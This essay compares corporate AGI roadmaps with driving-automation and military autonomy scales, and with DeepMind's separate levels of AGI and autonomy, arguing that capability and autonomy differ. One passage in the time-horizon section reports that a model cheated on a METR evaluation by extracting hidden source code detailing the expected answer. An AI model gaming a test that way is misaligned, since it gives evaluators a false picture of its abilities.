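# Corporate AGI roadmaps that measure progress by how autonomously AI acts

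## What an autonomy roadmap is and how a milestone can steer a company

Several of the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) describe their progress as a series of stages leading toward artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each company has its own definition of AGI, but the term roughly means AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people can. In the early stages a system answers questions, and in the later ones it takes on longer jobs while the person does less. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all have some version of this series. A roadmap is a stated sequence of future stages, and a milestone is a stage that a company aims to reach or claims to have reached. The stages form an autonomy scale if higher ones leave more of the work or the decisions to the machine.

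Several companies measure skill and autonomy on a single scale, as if a more skilled system and a less supervised one were the same kind of advance. This is odd because two equally skilled systems can differ greatly in how much they do unasked.

### Capability and autonomy

A programmer's program crashes on the thirty-first of the month, and she asks an AI system to find out why. The system reads the code and the error message, replies that a table of days has only thirty slots, points to the line that needs changing, and stops. She edits the line, runs the tests and submits the change to her colleagues. A differently built system, given the same request, finds the same fault, edits the file, runs the tests, corrects its edit when they fail, runs them again and submits the fix, which she learns about from a notification.

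The diagnosis was the same both times. The two systems may have the same capability, meaning what a system can do when someone asks for it and sets it up well, and the same underlying model could power both. They differ in autonomy, which is how far people let a system work without directing, approving or correcting it. The explaining system is tool-like because it performs a bounded operation when someone invokes it and leaves the next step to that person. The repairing system is an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions, such as running code or using a website.

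Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use the words differently. They treat autonomy as a capacity to act without external direction or control, which makes it closer to a skill. A roadmap stage named only "agent" could therefore refer to an ability ("our system can work alone for a day") or a decision ("we let our system work alone for a day").

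Users can run the same model at different levels of autonomy. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve every action, but users can switch the approvals off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Stein, Cihon and colleagues, scores autonomy from the orchestration code, the program used to run an AI system, instead of from tests of the system in operation. The scoring covers how much impact the system can have and how much oversight it gets.

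It can be reasonable to put skill and autonomy on one line, because long jobs done without supervision require high reliability. Suppose a job takes 100 steps, any uncorrected mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job unaided with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the probability is about 90%. If a person catches and corrects every mistake, both systems finish. A gain in reliability that hardly shows under supervision can therefore decide whether unsupervised work is worth attempting. The model is crude, because real agents catch some of their own mistakes. But autonomy is mostly useless without the skill to support it, so the two tend to rise together.

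AI capability and autonomy are only correlated, though. In *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) write that capability "unlocks" higher autonomy but does not determine it. Designers and users still choose how much autonomy to give a system.

Anthropic's usage data fit that description fairly well. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, whereas capability gains alone should have produced jumps. From mid-January, the longest stretches became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suspects that the mix of users and projects changed, since the number of users doubled in those weeks, and nobody suggests that the models got worse. The company concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people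 give them. That is plausible, but it rests largely on one product whose median stretch lasts about 45 seconds, and Anthropic calls duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy because a better model may finish sooner.

### Time horizon, and what it leaves out

People most often link these roadmaps to a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a chart kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May 2026. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable on that set of tasks. It also cautions that the tasks are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems, and that the people it timed had little prior context for the work.

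To get the number, METR pays experts to do each task and records how long they take. It then runs the model six times on each task, fits a curve that predicts the model's success from the human time, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

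The horizon measures how difficult a task is, and METR rejects reading a 16-hour horizon as sixteen hours of independent work. Agents that succeed typically finish several times faster than a person would. The horizon also doesn't show how long people actually leave agents alone. It is probably mistaken for a measure of autonomy because the tests allow no human help, so it measures what agents can do with full autonomy.

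The number has also become harder to trust as it has grown. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) announced METR's next round of measurements in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful.

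In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overstate how long a real research task AI can complete. He cites internal OpenAI data in which the length of task AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those extrapolations implied. METR would concede part of this, since it describes its own tasks as much "cleaner" than paid work and has found that agents do worse on messier ones.

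### Autonomy in OpenAI's charter

The companies began to care about autonomy without needing a scale to prompt them. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* quoted the phrase in April 2018, when the charter was new. OpenAI's five-level scale, with agents as the third level, came six years later, so whatever effect it had inside the company, it did not introduce the goal of building a machine that works on its own.

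In the example of the crashing program, a system that diagnosed every fault better than any engineer but left each edit to a person would not qualify as AGI under the charter's wording, because it would not be highly autonomous. Morris and colleagues object instead to the definition's use of economic value, which seems to require that someone deploy the system. A company might hold back a fully capable system for legal, ethical or social reasons. They would rather define AGI by what a system could do, and they note that AGI need not be synonymous with autonomy.

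One shouldn't read too much into two words in a charter, though, because OpenAI has not kept to them. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which could include the system that only explains. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) restates the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but doesn't define AGI. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) interpreted that document as a turn away from AGI and toward questions of power.

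The choice of definition affects what counts as evidence of AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested in September 2026 that people may one day date the creation of AGI to about the time of the company's GPT-6 Astra model. High scores on puzzles give some support to the claim that a system is "smarter than humans", but they are weak evidence that it outperforms people at most paid work, with or without supervision.

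### Description, forecast and target

A company can use a list of stages to describe systems, make a forecast, or set a target, and what counts as failure depends on which it intends.

In July 2024, OpenAI's executives used their five levels descriptively, telling employees that the company was at Level 1 and close to Level 2, according to Goldman (2024) in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*. A description like this is wrong if it puts a system at the wrong level. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* makes a forecast, which events could prove wrong: within the next few years, AI doing AI research will become the main thing that sets the pace of progress.

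A target is a stage that staff are supposed to bring about and that managers can judge them by. In autumn 2025 OpenAI announced the goal of an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) declared on 6 September that the company had reached it. The next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A target can't be refuted, though people can miss it or decide that it was the wrong goal.

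These uses overlap, especially in a company. A company can influence whether forecasts about its own products come true, so those forecasts are partly plans. Description gets mixed in too when the company that set a target also decides whether it has met it. OpenAI, for example, defined the research intern milestone and reported reaching it "according to our measurements". The definition keeps the system "under human direction", so a milestone on the way to automation can still involve a person.

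### How a target could change what a company builds

If roadmaps push companies toward agents and away from tools, they most likely do it as targets. The route might look like this:

1. Leaders name a milestone, for instance an agent that repairs software.
2. They choose a measure for it, such as the share of faults the system repairs with no human help.
3. Managers assign teams and computing power to raising that number.
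4. Researchers train models on long tasks and reward them for finishing independently.
5. Product teams build around what the resulting models do well, which is taking over whole jobs.

Much of the damage, if it is damage, happens at the second step, when the leaders choose what to measure. The explaining system from the earlier example scores zero on their measure, even if programmers who use it repair faults faster and understand their code better afterwards. It might have scored highest if the leaders had measured the time from a crash to a fix that the programmer can explain. The later steps on the list could follow from the leaders' choice without anyone at the company deciding that tools were a bad idea.

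This is a hypothesis, and it has serious rivals. One is that training methods alone could draw researchers toward agents, even without a milestone. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, has driven gains in coding and mathematics because software can check the answers. It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. A test suite can check a code fix in seconds, but a person has to read an explanation to judge it.

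Customer demand is another possible explanation for the AI companies' move into agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention that Salesforce, which sells business software, set a goal of deploying "one billion agents" by the end of 2025. That goal counts deployments and is unrelated to stages toward AGI. If firms without an AGI roadmap rushed into agents at the same time, demand or fashion may explain much of what the AI companies did too. The causation could also run the other way, with executives naming a milestone because their teams were already about to reach it.

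Timing would help distinguish these explanations. If milestones steer companies, staff and computing power should shift after a company names a stage, and shift more than at competitors with similar customers and training methods but no such stage. The strongest evidence would be a company following its milestone when the market favored the opposite direction.

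## The driving automation levels that the AI scales took as a model

The car industry has used numbered levels of automation since 2014, so the effects of adopting such a scale have been visible there for longer than at any AI company. In January of that year SAE International, an engineering society that writes vehicle standards, published J3016, which sorts driving automation into six levels numbered 0 to 5. Morris and colleagues cite it as a precedent for Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, and Stein and colleagues drew on it for their method of scoring agents.

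### Six levels and four questions

J3016 covers the "dynamic driving task", which consists of steering, controlling speed, watching the road and reacting to what happens there. The task excludes choosing where to go and when to leave. SAE International's *Automated Driving*, a summary of the first edition, separates the levels by who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road, who takes over when something goes wrong, and under which conditions the system works. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) keeps all four criteria under more technical names.

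| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over on failure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Person and system | Person | Person | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Person | Person | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | Person | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
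| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

A car with automatic emergency braking can still be at Level 0, because a momentary intervention doesn't change the driver's job. A Level 1 feature handles either steering or speed. The usual example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. A Level 2 feature handles both, while the driver watches for hazards that the system can't recognize.

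At Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task, and the person may stop supervising but must be ready to take over. A Level 4 system handles its own failures by reaching a "minimal risk condition", for instance by pulling onto the shoulder, switching on the hazard lights and calling for help. Level 5 extends this to every road and all weather in which a typically skilled person could reasonably drive, so a Level 5 car may still stop in a blizzard that would stop a human driver.

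The steps between levels differ in kind. Up to Level 2, the machine takes over more of the physical control. At Level 3 it takes over watching the road, and at Level 4 the responsibility for dealing with failure. Between Levels 4 and 5, the person's role while the system is driving stays the same, and only the range of conditions grows. SAE International describes the division of roles and the operating conditions as separate axes, which it collapsed into one "for simplicity", and it asks anyone describing a feature at Levels 1 to 4 to give both.

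Airport shuttles that run on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades. A Level 3 car that copes with mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to build, despite its lower level. The conditions in which a system works, known in the standard as its operational design domain, can matter more to the engineer than the level.

### One motorway journey at three levels

Suppose a woman drives to work, mostly by motorway, in a Level 2 car. After joining the motorway, she switches on the system, which keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. She is still the driver and has to watch the road. If a ladder falls off a lorry, the system may not recognize it, so she has to notice it and brake.

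On another day she has a Level 3 car with a feature for slow, stop-and-go traffic, which is SAE International's own example of the level. In a jam, she switches the feature on and starts reading. The car now has to deal with the ladder. Ten minutes later, traffic speeds up beyond what the feature can handle. The car prompts her to take over, and its designers are supposed to have left her enough time to respond. If she does nothing, the car may stop in its lane with its hazard lights on, but Level 3 doesn't require that backup. She also has to notice some failures without a prompt, such as a broken suspension. If she falls asleep, she is still the designated fallback under J3016, even though she is failing in that role.

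A Level 4 motorway feature would let a commuter sleep. Before her exit, the car alerts her that she should drive the rest of the way, and if she stays asleep, it brings itself to a safe stop. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* distinguishes trips on which a person must drive when prompted "in order to maintain safety" from trips on which they must do so only "in order to reach your destination". The commuter's trip is the second kind, because sleeping through the alert makes her late for work but doesn't put her in danger.

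A Level 4 system also has some authority over when the user can take back control. A Level 3 system disengages immediately on request, but a Level 4 system may delay, for example in the middle of a tight curve or in a convoy whose gaps are too small for a human driver to manage safely.

These roles are technical, and the law may divide the blame for a crash differently. They depend on the feature's design, not on what the car or the person does during a particular drive. The manufacturer assigns the level, and SAE International describes the levels as "assigned, rather than measured" because no set of tests could conclusively establish which level a feature belongs to. A prototype intended for Level 4 is already at Level 4 while a test driver sits behind the wheel to correct it, and a Level 5 feature would not automatically lose its level if it met a road it could not handle.

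Assigning the level by what a system is designed to do makes sense if the purpose is to tell people what their job is in the car. But it makes the level a poor measure of progress, because a system counts as Level 4 as soon as a company starts designing it for Level 4.

### From undersea robots to cars

Numbered levels of automation are much older than J3016. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely operated underwater vehicles, in particular how people should control their manipulators and sensors with a computer's help. At Level 1 of their ten-level scale, the person gets no help. The computer then offers a full set of options, narrows them to a few, and at Level 4 suggests one. At Level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at Level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it in time. From Level 7 it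 acts first and informs the person afterwards, with less and less obligation to do so, until at Level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

This scale describes a single decision. It doesn't fit a whole machine very well, because a machine makes many decisions and can handle each one differently. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) addressed this, in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, by splitting a system's work into four functions, each with its own level: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. The AI system that explained a programmer's crash and left the repair to her would score high on analysis and low on action, and a single score for the whole system would hide that difference. Parasuraman and his colleagues also wanted designers to choose the right level for each function, and warned that automation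 changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

J3016 uses a single number again, although the questions behind it resemble those four functions. According to In Compliance Magazine's *SAE Publishes New J3016 Information Report*, the first edition gave detailed definitions only for the three highest levels, so it began mainly as an account of cars that do all of the driving. Later versions kept the six levels. SAE International's 2016 revision covered the full range, and the 2018 revision added terms and corrected a few errors. The 2021 edition, which SAE International wrote with the International Organization for Standardization, allowed the human fallback for a Level 3 vehicle to be outside it and take over by remote control.

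### Whether the levels form a ranking

J3016 does not present its levels as a ranking. The 2021 text calls them nominal, meaning that the numbers serve as labels, and says they imply no "hierarchy in terms of relative merit, technology sophistication, or order of deployment", so Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2. The 2014 summary had already said that the levels "imply no particular order of market introduction".

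The same summary, however, describes "categorical distinctions for a step-wise progression through the levels", from no automation to full automation, which is hard to read as a description of mere labels. SAE International is right that the levels don't rank merit or order of release, and the airport shuttle supports its point about sophistication. But the levels are clearly ordered by how much of the job the machine does, since each one gives it at least as much as the level below. If SAE International had wanted unordered categories, letters or plain names would have worked better than the numbers 0 to 5.

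SAE International also refuses to call driving automation "autonomous", because people use the word for everything from Level 1 upwards, and because autonomy means self-governance in law, while even the most advanced system follows its users' commands. It rejects "self-driving" as well, because people use the term to mean different things.

Few people followed this advice. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) used the rejected word "autonomous" in its headline, though the article explained that the 2021 edition was meant to make clear that Levels 0 to 2 are not autonomous. Gardner Web's *Defining What Vehicle Automation Really Means* described the scale as running from "100% human control" to "0% human control". J3016 allows no such percentages. It also rules out fractional levels such as 2.5 and avoids the word "control". Someone still dispatches even a driverless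 Level 4 car, and someone may assist it remotely. The same article described carmakers as rushing to make their cars better able to drive themselves, and warned that the race could leave people confused about what "autonomous driving" means. Tesla sold a package called "Full Self-Driving" while telling California's regulators that it was a Level 2 system.

Regulators read the levels more carefully, or at least used them more narrowly. In 2016, the US road safety agency replaced its own five-level scale with SAE International's. Some American states have defined an autonomous vehicle roughly as one at Level 3 or above. These definitions draw the legal line at J3016's most important distinction, which is whether a person is driving.

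### Did companies climb the levels in order?

Developers of self-driving cars mostly did not move through the levels in order. In the early 2010s, before J3016 existed, Google's car project gave employees a system that drove on motorways under their supervision. Video from the cars showed people looking at their phones, and in one case asleep. Google gave up on driver assistance and set out to remove the driver. Its successor, Waymo, opened rides with nobody at the wheel to the public around Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to other cities. These rides are Level 4 because the cars work only within a defined area. Honda released the first approved Level 3 cars in Japan in 2021, a few months after the Phoenix rides opened, so the public could ride in a Level 4 car before they could buy a Level 3 one.

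General Motors moved down the scale in December 2024, when it stopped funding the driverless taxis of its subsidiary Cruise and shifted its effort to driver assistance. Tesla has come closest to moving up. It sold Level 2 cars for about a decade before it started a taxi service in Austin in 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat.

Google had run into an old problem. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) observed that automation had been creating jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Level 2 fits this description closely, since people must watch a system that they almost never have to correct. At Level 3 they can stop watching, but they must take over at short notice, when they may have no idea what is happening on the road. Better technology doesn't obviously help, because a system that fails less often gives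 people less practice at taking over and less reason to stay alert.

Automation researchers were interested in middle levels for a different reason. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined them as a way to keep operators involved, so that operators would understand the situation and perform better when it changed. On that view, a middle level can be the right place to stop. Level 3 in J3016 has the opposite effect because it doesn't require the person to stay involved but still keeps her as the backup.

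Google decided to remove the driver before SAE International had numbered the levels of driving automation, because supervised automation had gone badly in its own tests. This counts against the claim that milestones steer companies by moving them up a scale one level at a time. The top of a scale may still attract money and talent, but Google's choice is no evidence of that.

### The older case against levels

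US military researchers had argued about levels of autonomy for years before the car industry adopted them. War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* said that people who present such levels "rarely agree" on what they are. In 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Department of Defense, recommended that the department abandon the debate over defining them.

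*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) quotes the task force's reasons at length. The task force thought people had misread Sheridan's scale to mean that a vehicle operates at one level at a time, that a person hands over a complete task, and that each level is harder to build than the last. In reality, a mission consists of many functions that change as it goes on, often run at the same time, and can each be split differently between person and computer. The task force considered the levels useful for describing what goes on inside a system but "not suitable to describe specific milestones of an autonomous system". AI companies later used levels for something close to this second purpose.

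The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* describes some drones that take off, land and fly between waypoints automatically, while people on the ground operate them and coordinate with troops. No single level of autonomy describes such an aircraft. The report recommended replacing levels with its own framework for designing autonomous systems.

A roadmap can also do without levels. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) presented the Pentagon's plans three years later and organized them by research area, including machine perception, collaboration between people and machines, teams of machines, and testing. Someone following that plan could make progress on collaboration without getting any closer to removing the person.

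Bradshaw and colleagues add several objections to the task force's. In their view, levels treat different kinds of work, such as reasoning and acting, as interchangeable. They encourage designers to think of activity as a sequence when much of it happens at once. They describe how to divide work between people and machines but leave out how the two could help each other do it, and they give designers little guidance on what to build.

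Perhaps the most useful objection is that the levels can't always be put in order. Bradshaw and colleagues split autonomy into self-sufficiency and self-directedness, roughly capability and freedom to act, and a machine that is high on one and low on the other has no obvious place on a single scale. A large team of NASA engineers micromanaged the early Mars rovers because mistakes would have been so serious, although the rovers could have done more alone. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. They use over-trust for the opposite mistake, giving a machine more freedom than it can handle. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, similarly argues that high automation can go together with high human control.

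They also object to treating full autonomy as a "holy grail". As an example, they cite the US Navy's hope that more autonomous machines would let it run large ships with smaller crews, which they consider shortsighted. A colleague who does every task well alone but can't coordinate with anyone is a nuisance on a team whose goals keep shifting. They accept that minimizing human involvement makes sense for some jobs, such as some in manufacturing. But they point out that human experts played crucial roles in nearly all of the most demanding deployments up to then, from military drones to disaster robots, and argue that this wasn't only because the machines were still limited.

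Some of this criticism does not apply to SAE International's J3016. It assigns levels to features rather than vehicles, so the same car can have Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 motorway assistance, a Level 3 traffic jam feature and Level 4 parking. It also splits the driving task into functions before assigning a level. J3016 gives designers no guidance on teamwork, but it was intended as a common vocabulary rather than a design specification.

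It probably succeeded at that. Assembly Magazine's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation* called it the car industry's most-cited reference on driving automation, and a legislator who writes "Level 3" can point to a definition that manufacturers already use. Morris and colleagues go further and write that the levels allowed "clear discussions of policy and progress", but they offer no evidence. Their claim is plausible for policy, because laws have to establish who is driving, but harder to accept for progress, because the levels don't measure difficulty and companies went through them out of order.

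### What doesn't carry over to general AI

J3016 covers a single task, driving, so it can list the task's parts and specify whether a person or the system does each one. No such list exists for "most cognitive work", because tasks like drafting contracts and looking for new materials have few parts in common. A scale that covers both must either stay vague or use one kind of work to represent the rest.

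Operating conditions are also easier to define for a car than for an AI agent. A manufacturer can limit a feature to motorways, daylight and speeds below 60 km/h, and the car can prevent it from engaging anywhere else. An AI agent with internet access has no comparable boundary. The closest equivalent may be the software container in which developers isolate an agent from the machine it runs on. Stein and colleagues had three people score ten applications for autonomy. It was hard to rate consistently how constrained the environment was, partly because an agent inside a container may still reach other systems through their programming interfaces. Agreement was worse on what actions the agents could take, at 0.30 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

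Level 4 means that a car can always reach a reasonably safe state without help, which is possible to define because a car in trouble can usually pull over. For an AI agent, the safest response depends on the job. If it is halfway through moving a company's customer records to a new database, stopping may be the most harmful thing it could do. Stein and colleagues list fallback among the features that distinguish the driving levels, but they leave it out of their scoring of agents, along with other features that depend on the model or on how people deploy it.

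Finally, under J3016 the user chooses the destination. A taxi company may automate that choice too, but this doesn't change the car's level, and a Level 5 car still goes where someone wants to go. In research, choosing the goal is harder to separate from the rest of the task, because deciding which question to pursue is a large part of a researcher's work. Anyone designing a scale for AI research therefore has to decide whether a system that chooses its own questions ranks above one that answers the questions people give it.

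## Google DeepMind's levels of AGI and its separate levels of autonomy

Google DeepMind's researchers rated skill and autonomy on separate scales. They released their paper in November 2023, presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Vienna in summer 2024, and were still revising it in September 2025. One of the eight authors is Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who coined the term "artificial general intelligence" in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later DeepMind paper, quotes the book's description of AGI, which includes "autonomous self-control". The 2023 paper does not require this of AGI.

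In the abstract of an early version of *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) hoped their framework would be useful in the same way as the levels of autonomous driving, by providing a common language for comparing models and measuring progress. The current abstract keeps the aim of a common language but no longer mentions autonomous driving. The comparison was always loose, because an SAE level describes who does which part of the driving, whereas DeepMind's main scale describes how well a system does a task and leaves out who is in charge.

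### Performance and generality

The main scale is a grid of performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a given task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. Morris and colleagues filled in the grid with examples from 2023.

| Level | Threshold | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small online jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
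| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant | None yet |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
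| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet (artificial superintelligence) |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. It could therefore write contracts better than nearly every lawyer and still be Emerging AGI, if it did most other work no better than an unskilled person. "Levels of AGI" rates the chatbots of September 2023 as Competent at short essays and simple programs but Emerging overall. It says "Competent AGI" probably best matches many existing definitions of AGI, but it places the definition in OpenAI's charter higher, at Exceptional.

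Morris and colleagues didn't include a benchmark with their grid. They didn't list the tasks that count as "most cognitive tasks", and they declined to say what share of them a system must pass, though they guessed it would be very high but below 100%. Any claim that a model has reached Competent AGI is therefore an opinion, at least until someone builds the benchmark.

The generality axis is also crude, since it has only two values. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use gradations for generality too, and rate AI agents separately on generality, autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, which gives each agent a profile rather than a single level.

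### Potential, not deployment

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI and derived the grid from six principles for defining it. The principle that matters most for autonomy is "Focus on Potential, not Deployment", which also underlies their objection to the definition in OpenAI's charter. Under this principle, a system that demonstrably can do the required tasks is an AGI even if no one ever uses it, so a company could build AGI and leave every decision with people.

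Potential and deployment are harder to separate in practice. To show that a system can run a three-month research project alone, someone has to let it run one, or something very similar. The system then acts autonomously, though only in a test, where mistakes should do less harm. Morris and colleagues also want benchmarks to resemble real use. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert based on the quality of its pictures, but concede that it may be only Competent in practice because most people can't write the prompts that produce its best results.

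Another principle is to focus on "the Path to AGI, not a Single Endpoint". Each level is meant to have its own benchmarks, risks, and changes in how people and AI work together. This makes the framework a roadmap in that it lays out a sequence of stages, though it has no dates and doesn't commit DeepMind to reaching any of the stages.

A third principle covers metacognition, a system's grasp of its own abilities. This includes knowing when to ask a person for clarification or help, which the later version of the paper added to the list of things an AGI benchmark should test. Rewarding this skill is sensible. If a company measures its software agent by the share of faults it repairs without human help, asking a good question lowers the agent's score. A benchmark of the kind Morris and colleagues describe would give the agent credit for asking.

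### The six levels of autonomy

Morris and colleagues set out levels of autonomy in a second table, defined by the working relationship between the person and the AI. They criticize older scales, including Sheridan's, for measuring autonomy by how much control a designer gives the computer. They also predict which systems could "unlock" each level, using "possible" and "likely" to describe the chance that people could successfully deploy and adopt AI in that role.

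| Autonomy level | Division of work | Examples | Unlocked by | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil, typing in a text editor | No AI | Only those that exist already |
| 1, Tool | The person controls the task and automates mundane parts | Search engine, grammar checker, app that translates signs | Possible: Emerging Narrow AI. Likely: Competent Narrow AI | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
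| 2, Consultant | AI has a substantive role, but only when a person invokes it | Summarizing documents, generating code, recommending entertainment | Possible: Competent Narrow AI. Likely: Expert Narrow AI, Emerging AGI | Over-trust, radicalization, targeted manipulation |
| 3, Collaborator | Person and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Training against a chess program, socializing with AI characters | Possible: Emerging AGI. Likely: Expert Narrow AI, Competent AGI | Treating AI as a person, rapid social change |
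| 4, Expert | AI drives the interaction; the person guides it or does subtasks | Scientific discovery, such as protein folding | Possible: Exceptional Narrow AI. Likely: Expert AGI | Society-wide ennui, mass job loss, decline of human exceptionalism |
| 5, Agent | Fully autonomous AI | Autonomous personal assistants, not yet unlocked | Likely: Exceptional AGI, superintelligence | Misalignment, concentration of power |

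Both scales use the word "Expert", but with different meanings. Expert AGI is Level 3 on the performance scale and describes skill. "AI as an Expert" is Level 4 on the autonomy scale and means that the AI leads the work.

Narrow systems generally need a higher performance level than general ones to unlock the same role, because general systems perform unevenly across tasks. An Emerging AGI may already be Competent or even Expert at summarizing documents, which is enough to make it a useful consultant on documents.

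"Agent" is the top level of DeepMind's autonomy scale, but in most other usage the term requires much less autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition requires a language model to direct its own process and use of tools. A coding agent that works for ten minutes and then hands its changes to a programmer for review meets both definitions, but on DeepMind's scale it is at most a Collaborator or perhaps an Expert. OpenAI's own five-level scale puts agents third. A claim that "agents have arrived" can therefore be true on one company's scale and far too early on another's.

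### An expert that waits for questions

The second table's central claim is that a model's capability makes a level of autonomy possible but does not determine which level to use. According to the caption, the right level "need not be the maximum achievable" with the underlying model.

Suppose a housing charity has an Expert AGI, which does most cognitive work at least as well as the 90th percentile of people with the relevant skill. The charity could probably use it at Autonomy Level 4, where the system would interview a tenant facing eviction, choose the line of defence and draft the court papers, and would ask the charity's solicitor to check a fact or phone the landlord. The charity chooses Level 2 instead. The solicitor interviews the tenant and settles on an argument herself before asking the system to look for weaknesses. It points out that the landlord served the notice two days late,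 which she had missed, and does nothing further until she asks.

The charity has decent reasons for this. The solicitor answers to the court for what she files, and her trainees learn to run a case by watching her run one. An Expert rating also covers most tasks, not all, and nobody at the charity knows for certain where the exceptions are. But she sees fewer tenants than the system could, and some of those she doesn't see will go to court without any defence. Morris and colleagues say that designers and users should weigh such drawbacks, and that safety is one consideration among several, but they don't say how to weigh them.

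The system is at Level 3 for performance and Level 2 for autonomy. If the charity changed its policy, the system's autonomy would rise to Level 4 even though the model stayed the same. A single scale combining performance and autonomy would make the policy change look like technical progress.

Using the system as a consultant also doesn't make it safe. Over-trust is one of the risks that Morris and colleagues attach to Level 2, and an excellent adviser makes it more likely, because the solicitor will get used to its being right. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, warn that supervising a system more capable than oneself is difficult and gets harder as the gap widens. The solicitor still makes the formal decision, but how much she really decides depends on whether she can still tell good advice from bad.

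"Levels of AGI" also defends using no AI at all for education, enjoyment, assessment or safety. In its driving examples, even once cars can drive themselves everywhere, people may still want a manual one to teach a learner, hold a driving test, enjoy the road, or get home when the sensors fail. All four reasons apply to other work too. Assessment is probably the most pressing, since a school has to take the AI away to find out what a pupil can do alone.

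"Levels of AGI" describes two research programs behind its two tables. Building models moves systems up the performance levels, so that their abilities overlap increasingly with people's. Research on human-AI interaction is meant to make the same systems extend people's abilities, an aim dating to the "intelligence augmentation" of the 1960s. The housing charity needs both kinds of research, but only model building moves a system up DeepMind's grid.

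### How separate are the two scales?

Conceptually the separation is sound, and it is the best feature of the framework. The table of autonomy levels is less careful about it.

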